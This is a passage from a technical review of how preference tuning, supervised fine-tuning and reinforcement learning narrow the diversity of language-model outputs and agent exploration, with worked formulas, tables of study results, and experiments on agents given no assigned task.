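The mathematics of preference tuning gives a more direct reason to expect narrowing. A common method looks for the policy π that maximises

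E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and π_ref is the reference model, the version from before preference tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's answers, and it grows as the new model departs from the reference. The number β sets how heavily the method penalises that departure.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This is only true if

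r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives the solution, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, state as

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). If two answers were equally likely before and their rewards differ by 0.1, the new odds in favor of the higher-reward answer are exp(0.1/β) to 1. That is about 2.7 to 1 when β is 0.1, and about 148 to 1 when β is 0.02.

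| β | Two answers, rewards 0.1 apart | Ten answers, one with a reward 0.1 above the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% and 47.5% | Favourite rises from 10% to 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 73% and 27% | Favourite rises from 10% to 23% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% and 0.7% | Favourite rises from 10% to 94% |

With a weak penalty, a tiny difference in reward is enough to almost eliminate nine answers out of ten. This loss is part of the correct solution to the problem the developer set, so better optimisation won't prevent it. Training only approximates that solution, and often stops well short of it.

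Under the formula, answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, so preserving variety among equally good answers depends largely on whether reward models score them equally. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, 25 for each item. Reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less closely when the comparison was limited to answers that people considered similarly good. Some of that drop is inevitable, because correlations tend to fall when the things compared differ less. But when β is low, the exponential can turn small, unreliable differences in score into large differences in probability.

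### Raters' preference for typical text

Raters may also favour ordinary writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and link it to older findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to take in. They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a collection of answers with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and calculated how probable each answer was under a base model. Raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful.

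Zhang and colleagues then write the reward, leaving out random noise, as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is how good the answer really is and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the solution above gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Raising probabilities to a power γ greater than 1 shifts probability from rare answers to likely ones. Suppose a reference model has three equally good metaphors for time, and α is 0.1. Then γ is 2 if β is 0.1, and 5 if β is 0.025.

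| Metaphor | Reference model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 50% | 65.8% | 91.9% |
| Time is a thief | 30% | 23.7% | 7.1% |
| Time is a weaver | 20% | 10.5% | 0.9% |

Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These values can't be used directly in the formula, because the test measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. The paired answers were also matched only for correctness. If a clearer or more complete answer is both more probable and more helpful, as it might be, some of the apparent bias would be good judgement.

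### How similar the answers are

Jiang and colleagues gave the problem its best-known name, the "Artificial Hivemind". They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot, and put 100 of them to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, where 1 means practically identical. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

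Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is only about 0.1. But answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of such answers, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how they decided which ideas were different, 20% or 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same question exceeded 0.8, which is still two to three times the share found among pairs with different ideas.

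The two groups also disagree about the most famous example, metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors from 25 models formed two clusters, around a river and a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers, with many other comparisons appearing less often. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% contained a river and only 3.3% contained anything related to weaving. A revised version of the Hivemind paper more cautiously describes two regions that stand out in a two-dimensional plot. The correction makes the models look more repetitive on this question, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

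Neither group has answers from people for comparison. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and many people might use it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked language models for single-word answers, which avoids the problem of measuring similarity. Parikh put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. The models chose oak for a tree and hammer for a tool, each 95% of the time. When they could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

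Parikh also compared the results with published records of the examples people give, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. This is the strongest evidence that models are less varied than people, although naming a vegetable is a very different task from writing a story. The models' top answer had an average share of 63%. That share would have been 12% if they had picked among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, so the models were not just repeating the most common words.

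Some models conformed much more than others. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were given the other models' answers, measured in bits, with each extra bit meaning the answers were half as likely on average. Models from leading American companies averaged 1.54 bits, and models that hobbyists and others had tuned to have a personality averaged 2.50. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 conformed most, at 1.00. Many of the unusual models moved back towards the others when Parikh made them give their most probable answer every time, so they differed more in how widely they sampled than in which answers were most probable.

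### Which stage of training is responsible

In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, much of the diversity loss they blame on preference data happened before preference tuning. They had Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, continue poems. The base model scored 45.4% on their diversity measure. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, cut this by more than half, to 20.8%, and preference tuning then roughly halved it again, to 10.8%.

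Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed another open model, Olmo 3, through three different courses of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task, from summaries to mathematics, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

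| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of training methods but lost diversity at different points, which suggests that the training examples matter as well as the method. Think learned from the reasoning of just two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct began its supervised training from the narrowed Think model and regained some of the lost variety. Preference tuning then removed much of Instruct's variety, but Think had little left by that stage.

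The two versions differed in more than the source of their examples, so comparing them isn't a clean test of how many teachers a model needs. The high figure for RL-Zero also came with lower accuracy. Its variants answered between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness back further. They asked three base models to complete a sentence about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. With a plain opening, the metaphors varied, comparing time with anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's answer might, the models mostly repeated a few metaphors. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 then compared time with a river in 87% of its answers.

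Fortier and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to try to change which metaphors Llama used most. Adding one example of a metaphor that the model already tended to use made it much more common, appearing in 48% to 92% of answers on its topic. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. The model learned to use the sandwich metaphor only after the example was repeated five to seven times.

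Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens a sameness that pretraining has already produced. They have good evidence of this for a few short metaphors, but their main experiment used one small model and about a thousand examples, whereas companies use millions. The base models' answers also varied until something in the prompt suggested an assistant. Newer base models may have been trained on many chatbot answers from the web, so some of their most common answers could come from earlier assistants.

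Skobelev and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning can also make a model more varied. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, then divide the model's figure by the human figure. Suppose people split evenly among four answers, so two people's answers match 25% of the time. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, two of its answers will match 52% of the time. The ratio is about 2.1, so the model behaves as if it had fewer than two choices instead of four.

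Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, where 1 is the human level. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, and training moved them towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's and people's chances of a match can't exceed the square root of KL(people ‖ model), so a model that learns the human distribution well enough must also learn its variety.

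These results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. A base model already produces some answers more often than others, and the format of a helpful answer makes those more likely. Training on narrow examples strengthens this tendency, while training on a large and varied set can restore some of the lost variety. Preference tuning then removes more, especially from a model that still has variety. Parikh's census also shows the largest loss at supervised fine-tuning, in the three sets of open models where that could be checked, but Parikh cites a study that attributes most of the loss to preference tuning.

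If imitation causes most of the narrowing, user demand still contributes, but less directly. The people who write example answers try to write what a user would want. Many examples now come from other assistants that were themselves tuned to raters' preferences, so a new model may pick up those preferences even if no one rates its own answers. This inference is reasonable, but these studies did not test it.

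### When narrowing is what people want

For many questions, a model that varies its answers will get some wrong. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, suggest comparing the range of answers a model gives with the range it ought to give. A user who asks for 2 + 3 wants 5 every time, but one who asks for a random number from 1 to 10 should get 7 about a tenth of the time. GPT-4o may give 7 more than 60% of the time.

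Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone to separate real narrowing from the removal of mistakes. Real narrowing made up less than 10% of the lost diversity in one set of programming problems, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% in a test of following detailed instructions. Whether the loss is harmful therefore depends a good deal on the task.

Even in creative writing, users may prefer the narrower model. Olmo's stories lost 63% of their variety, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. The judge may have been biased toward typical writing, but base models also ramble, and most people want one good story and never see the others the model could have written. A company that serves users one at a time has little reason to notice that they are all getting similar stories.

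Safety is another reason to narrow a model's behaviour. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) regards lost diversity as a safety problem in itself, but acknowledges that developers deliberately push models towards what they consider safe and suppress dangerous tendencies. The objection is that the same training also affects unrelated subjects. Olmo's Think version lost 78% of its diversity on questions about contested values, where a single answer is hardest to defend. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

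### Recovering variety by prompting

Users can recover some of the lost variety by changing how they ask. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user requests several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. A model that tells the same coffee joke every time can then produce five different ones. In creative writing, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those to ordinary requests. On Tülu 3, the method preserved about 67% of the base model's diversity after preference tuning, compared with 24% for ordinary requests.

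The method may not depend much on asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with just asking for all the answers to a simple question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 87.2% when asked for probabilities as well. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A model can avoid repeating its earlier answers more easily when they are in the same conversation than when each answer comes from a new one.

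Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt's wording but still asked for one answer at a time. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery greatly increased the measured variety, and the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The new prompt may have changed the language of the answers more than their ideas.

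Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting or sampling alone can't solve the problem. When they stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, accuracy fell and almost no variety returned. This is good evidence against that remedy, but it doesn't rule out others. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a tuned model can still produce many answers that it rarely gives first. However, a user has to know that the first answer is one of many before asking for more.

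### Whether varied answers amount to exploration

Exploring means trying something, seeing what happens and using the result. A model that writes fifty different metaphors in fifty separate conversations isn't exploring in this sense, because nothing it learns in one conversation reaches the next. Variety is better understood as a precondition for exploration, since a search can't find an answer it never tries.

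In the earlier example of three metaphors, the reference model has a 20% chance of producing the weaver metaphor on each try and an 89% chance of producing it at least once in ten. With γ at 5, the chance in ten tries falls to 9%. Missing a metaphor hardly matters, but for other tasks the rare answer could be the only approach that solves the problem. This also limits reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers that the model produces.

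Karouzos and colleagues found signs that less varied output limits what a model gains from repeated attempts, using tasks whose answers a program could check. On programming problems, the Think model solved 87.7% with one attempt and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. When each had 16 attempts and needed only one to work, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. In algebra, they compared two models that were each right about 49% of the time. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved accuracy by 15% for the model with more varied correct answers and by 7% for the other.

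But variety only partly makes up for lower accuracy. On the school mathematics problems, the same kind of vote raised the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%, yet the base model was still less accurate than Think with a single answer. Extra variety is most useful when a model is often wrong and something else, such as a program that runs the code, can identify the right answer.

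An operator can also add variety, as Earle and colleagues did by giving their picture-breeding agents personalities. The need for this suggests that models can still favor typical options when they are searching and not just answering a question, even before any task reward narrows what they try.

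## How training on tasks narrows how agents explore

Reinforcement learning on tasks usually makes a language model better at those tasks but less varied in how it approaches them. A trained agent may also start acting in an unfamiliar environment before exploring it. Rewarding exploration during training can correct much of this, at least in small text-based worlds.

### Acting before looking

In a simulated kitchen, an agent had to cool a mug in the fridge and put it on the coffee machine. It took dozens of steps to find the mug, then tried to cool it while standing away from the fridge. The simulator returned a message that nothing happened. The agent gave the same command for each of its last five steps and ran out of time at step 100. Another agent had notes from exploring beforehand, including that it had to stand next to things before using them, and it finished in seven steps.

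Ye and colleagues present these two runs as an example of premature exploitation, in which an agent acts on habits from training before it has learned enough about its environment. It may confidently follow a plan that doesn't suit the environment, or misunderstand what a command needs to work. The habits are often sensible. An agent that has cooled hundreds of mugs has little reason to study a fridge unless that fridge works differently from the ones it has used.

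### How rewards make a model less random

Most of the studies in this section train models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and each attempt then gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1 each, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the right attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones.

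Suppose a model has two valid ways to solve a problem, and uses one in 20% of its attempts and the other in 2%. In a group of eight attempts, the common method appears at least once 83% of the time and the rare one 15% of the time. Most updates therefore strengthen the common method, and because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare method tends to become less likely even though it is just as correct.

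Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model can learn nothing from the hard problems it most needs to learn from. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

Researchers measure a policy's randomness by its entropy. A choice among four equally likely openings has an entropy of 2 bits. If one opening has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reinforcement learning reducing this randomness. The base model began 16 answers to a mathematics problem in 15.6 different ways on average. After reinforcement learning, it had only 3.2 different openings and consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem".

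Training raised the model's accuracy on competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, but much of the accompanying loss of variety was unnecessary. Zhang, Lu and colleagues let the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This hybrid reached 18.4% accuracy. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It has to run both models at every step, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for practical use. Making the base model start with "Alright" was enough to produce about a third of the improvement.

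### The dispute over what training adds

A model that gets more answers right may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve. To tell which, researchers let it attempt each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

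Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, success with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

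A model given many attempts is also more likely to guess correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one attempt. Making the trained model as random as the base model closed only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly selects from solutions the base model already has, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

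In May 2025, researchers at NVIDIA argued that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve if it continues for long enough. Their method, ProRL, trains a model on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model, which limits how far training can change the model. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which some of ProRL's creators co-wrote, tested this claim by giving models 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

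Even with thousands of attempts, luck affects which rare successes show up, but it should add about as many solved questions as it removes, so the imbalance suggests a real loss. Some gains also looked real. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, it was only more reliable. It solved 96% at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts.

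Wu and colleagues also found that entropy can be misleading. The ProRL model's final answers became more alike even though its token choices became more random. A model can word its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same conclusion.

Agents that use tools might be different, because the result of one action can lead to an action the model would not otherwise have considered. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the first. After training, the model could solve five questions it couldn't solve before and could no longer solve one, a difference small enough to be chance. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation. A model trained to copy expert searches on the same 200 problems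 missed nine questions that the reinforcement-learning model solved, and solved only one that the reinforcement-learning model missed.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents more widely and found mostly narrowing. It compared 14 base models with their fully trained versions on three sets of tool-use tasks. Given up to 128 attempts, the base model benefited more from repeated tries in 36 of 42 comparisons, after allowing for how much room each had to improve. For example, on a simulated shopping site, training raised the share of tasks that Google's Gemma 4 31B always completed from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share it never completed from 12.4% to 44%. The trained models had gone through several kinds of training, and the base models had help from software that tolerated badly formatted commands, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain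 all of the change.

| Test | Attempts per problem | Solved at least once before training | Solved at least once after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: ProRL, second version | 1,024 to 16,384 | 2,563 of 3,404 | 2,436 of 3,404 |
| Zhai and colleagues: two-step searches | 64 | 77 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Oh and colleagues: Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 128 | 87.6% | 56.0% |

By late 2026, most of the evidence supported a modest version of the claim by Yue and colleagues, that standard training makes solutions the model could already produce much more likely, adds a few new ones and loses others. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly attributes the improvement to changes in the model's output probabilities rather than to changes in how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Longer or different training might still do better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes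 a team that cancelled a long training run after its model solved 19 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 20 for the base model. The team had not tried ProRL's method and still considers it an open question whether that method would do better.

Training can also expand the range of problems a model can solve if the model gets help with ones it fails to solve on its own. Cai and colleagues added a teacher's worked solutions for about 20 chosen problems in each of three rounds, followed by reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

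### Measuring how well agents explore

Solving the same problem many times is not the same as exploring a place. To measure exploration itself, Ye and colleagues calculated the share of listed checkpoints that an agent found in each environment:

exploration coverage = (1/M) Σ 1[cᵢ found]

where M is the number of checkpoints and 1[cᵢ found] is 1 if the agent found checkpoint i and 0 if it didn't. The checkpoints, which are the places, objects and possible actions mentioned earlier, come from the simulator's internal records. A program checks the agent's actions and the simulator's replies against the list, so no person or AI model has to judge how well it explored.

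Each agent had up to 100 steps in each environment. It had no task, but was instructed to be curious and explore systematically. It then wrote notes about what it had found. A separate copy of Qwen3-4B, the same for every agent, used the notes to attempt tasks.

| Explorer | Exploration coverage | Change in task success from its notes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
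| Qwen2.5-7B after task-only training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task-only training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Ye and colleagues found that task-only training reduced coverage in both models they trained this way. Qwen2.5-7B also stopped sooner, after about 9 steps on average instead of 50. In one bedroom, a task-trained agent declared at its first step that it was done. Its notes contained only general knowledge about households and a statement that it needed to explore.

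Notes from shallow exploration made the other agent slightly worse at its tasks. Incomplete or mistaken notes can distract an agent or send it to the wrong place. However, coverage doesn't capture everything that makes exploration useful. Task training lowered Qwen3-4B's coverage, but its notes then hurt the other agent's performance less.

Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception to the general pattern. It found most of what there was to find, even though Anthropic almost certainly trained it on many tasks. Training on tasks therefore doesn't have to destroy the ability to explore, although the test can't show which part of Anthropic's training preserved that ability.

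### Training agents to explore first

In their mixed training, Ye and colleagues rewarded task attempts for success and exploration runs for coverage, with five task attempts for every exploration run. This method scores exploration directly, whereas in the free-play proposal later task rewards would shape it. Coverage also gives partial credit, so the agent can learn from a group of poor exploration runs if some score higher than others.

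They tested each agent both when it started the task immediately and when it explored first and then used its own notes. The table shows average success across three environments.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, immediate start | Qwen3-4B, exploring first | Qwen2.5-7B, immediate start | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.1% |
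| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% | 70.9% | 73.1% |

When both versions of Qwen3-4B explored first, the one with mixed training succeeded 79.5% of the time, against 73.5% for the one trained only on tasks. The gap was still more than three points when the agents started immediately. Learning to explore also seems to have changed how the agent behaved during tasks. In failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%.

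The exploration phase added 2.3 points for the agent with mixed training, but it also used extra steps. A stricter test would give the other agent the same number of extra steps to work on its task. Very short exploration did harm here too, as notes from either trained explorer made a separate agent less successful when the explorer had only ten steps.

The ratio of task attempts to exploration runs in training strongly affects how well a model performs. On household tasks with an immediate start, Qwen3-4B succeeded 84.6% of the time after task-only training and 90.5% with five task attempts per exploration run. With ten exploration runs per task attempt, the rate fell to 60.9%. Ye and colleagues chose the five-to-one ratio using one of the environments in their main test, which may slightly inflate the final result.

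These experiments are good evidence that exploring before a task can help an agent that explores well. But the reward for coverage was still an objective, because the designers chose the checkpoints and filtered them for relevance. The results therefore support exploring without a task, but they don't show that exploring without any objective helps. They also depend on a simulator that can list everything worth finding, and no such list exists for a real building. Many real environments are also too large to explore fully in advance, and Ye and colleagues suggest that agents will need to explore during tasks as well.

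### Learning to predict the consequences of actions

A simpler change to training can preserve some variety without rewarding exploration. Before reinforcement learning, an agent often learns by imitating records of a stronger agent at work. The records contain both the commands and the computer's replies, but standard training only asks the model to reproduce the commands. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained it to predict the replies as well, by minimising

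L = −(Σ log p(command tokens) + λ Σ log p(reply tokens)) / (N_commands + λ N_replies)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each correct token, the two N's count the tokens of each kind, and λ sets how much weight the replies get. Setting λ to 0 gives standard training, and the researchers mainly used 1. Unlike the curiosity methods described earlier, which reward an agent for being surprised, this method trains it to be less surprised.

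The two kinds of imitation produced similar agents at first. After identical reinforcement learning, they differed on 89 tasks that involved typing commands into a computer:

| Model | Imitation training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Commands only | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Commands and replies | 7.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Commands only | 12.3% | 23.6% |
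| Qwen3-8B | Commands and replies | 11.0% | 27.0% |

The smaller model's success rate on a single attempt rose, but its gain within 16 attempts was within the margin of error. The larger model's success rate on a single attempt fell slightly, but it solved more tasks within 16 attempts. The smaller model also did better on an unfamiliar set of code-editing tasks, where its single-attempt success rate rose from 9.7% to 13.9%.

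The agents also trained on the computer's replies kept more entropy, mostly in the later parts of commands, such as settings and file paths. In one task, such an agent tried launch settings for a program one at a time until it found an amount of memory that worked. Adding the same amount of randomness to the commands-only agent didn't close the gap, so the useful difference was in which alternatives the agent considered. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues trace this to the imitation stage. Learning commands alone made the model worse than the original at predicting what the computer would do, and learning the replies as well prevented this.

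### Sending small models ahead

Exploring with a large language model takes a lot of computation, because every move requires a calculation through billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, use "scouts" to explore instead. These are networks with roughly 10,000 parameters that run on ordinary processors. A scout learns a game such as Sudoku or a small Rubik's Cube by trial and error. A program turns records of the scout's play into text, the language model learns to imitate them, and reinforcement learning improves the model further.

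On a scale where 1 is roughly a perfect score, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.18 across six kinds of game without training and 0.38 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It averaged 0.73 after imitating the scouts and 0.86 after further training, slightly above the best scouts' 0.83. On the hardest cube puzzles in the main test, the whole process took 9.6 hours of GPU time, compared with 24 for direct training.

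The scouts didn't need to be experts. Wang and colleagues stopped training a Sudoku scout early, when it solved only 55% of puzzles, yet the language model that learned from it eventually solved 98%. Direct reinforcement learning had reached only 6%, probably because the language model saw too few successes to learn from without the scout.

Sending scouts resembles Branwen's proposal that one machine should explore and others should copy what it learns. But the scouts explored to earn the game's reward, so their success is evidence for reducing what agents lose by exploring, not for removing the objective. They also had few legal moves and a simulator where they could fail thousands of times and lose almost nothing.

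## What AI agents do and learn when given no task

Many language-model agents do little without a task, and the busier ones tend to return to a few themes that vary by model. In the most detailed experiment so far, agents that spent thirty hours on a simulated island with no assigned task generally did better than newcomers at three of four goals set afterwards. This is good evidence that agents can learn something useful in free time, but the experiment did not test whether they would have learned more by practising.

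### Recurring themes

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a place to store notes, a way to message a human operator and permission to do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle opened the next. Szeider ran each model three times and found three patterns:

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
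|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent studied how ants find short routes by laying scent trails, then designed a search algorithm with a second, repellent scent. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run code, so it traced through the program by reasoning and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and planned to make a broader prediction next time.

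The set-up encouraged some of this. An agent with only its notes and an operator has little to investigate apart from ideas and itself, and the prompt described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration". Szeider also used settings that reduce randomness in a model's output, which tends to make repeated runs alike. Those settings can't fully explain the similarity between runs, because Grok had the least random setting and its runs varied the most.

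In *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, the software engineer Changkun Ou gave coding agents a clean computer and let them choose their own goals for 42 rounds. Anthropic's Claude built a version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. Ou restarted the experiment several times, and each agent always returned to the same theme, though sometimes in a different programming language. By the end, both agents' code had become too tangled to maintain.

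Ou then suggested that a Claude agent spend about 80% of its effort on improving existing work and 20% on exploring. The agent went deeper into the mathematics of such grids, whereas an agent without this advice kept adding shallow features. This suggests that an agent may use its freedom better with a little structure, though it is only a single informal comparison.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, propose its own tasks and keep notes between runs. It chose standard programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a prime-number checker. It was good at solving these tasks but poor at choosing them. When it didn't record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same one again. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often kept rereading the same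 ones. Its tasks were most varied when it recorded each one along with its actions and the outcome.

### Agents that mostly read

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less activity than in these examples when they put ten mostly small or older models in simulated public-service workplaces. Each workplace was a set of files, such as a hospital's staffing tables or proposals for a city budget, with problems that an agent could find and fix. The open-ended prompts were "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task".

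In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns each, the agents read the workplace records 97% of the time but produced a document or set themselves a task only 19% of the time. In 80% of runs they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time. About a third of their exploring was rereading files. When Kozachek and Srivastava instead asked for a short summary, agents produced something in 86% of runs, although only half of those agents read the records first.

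How often agents produced anything varied widely by model. Google's Gemma 3 12B never did, while the Swiss model Apertus 8B did in 90% of runs, though much of its output was empty boilerplate. The set-up may have caused some of the inactivity, because agents could not ask a person questions. In about a third of runs, the agent said it needed an instruction.

Agents that can talk to people don't necessarily take the initiative either. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six long-running agents on the chat service Discord. Most of their messages were responses to people or to other agents, perhaps partly because the software's default instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals.

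### A population that had to survive

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, put 20 agents in a grid world where they had no assigned goal but needed food to stay alive. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps and could move, share or steal energy, reproduce, and leave written notes for others to read and edit. The researchers varied how much the prompt encouraged the agents, with five runs of each version:

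| Version | Average steps before the population died out or the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical rules only | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
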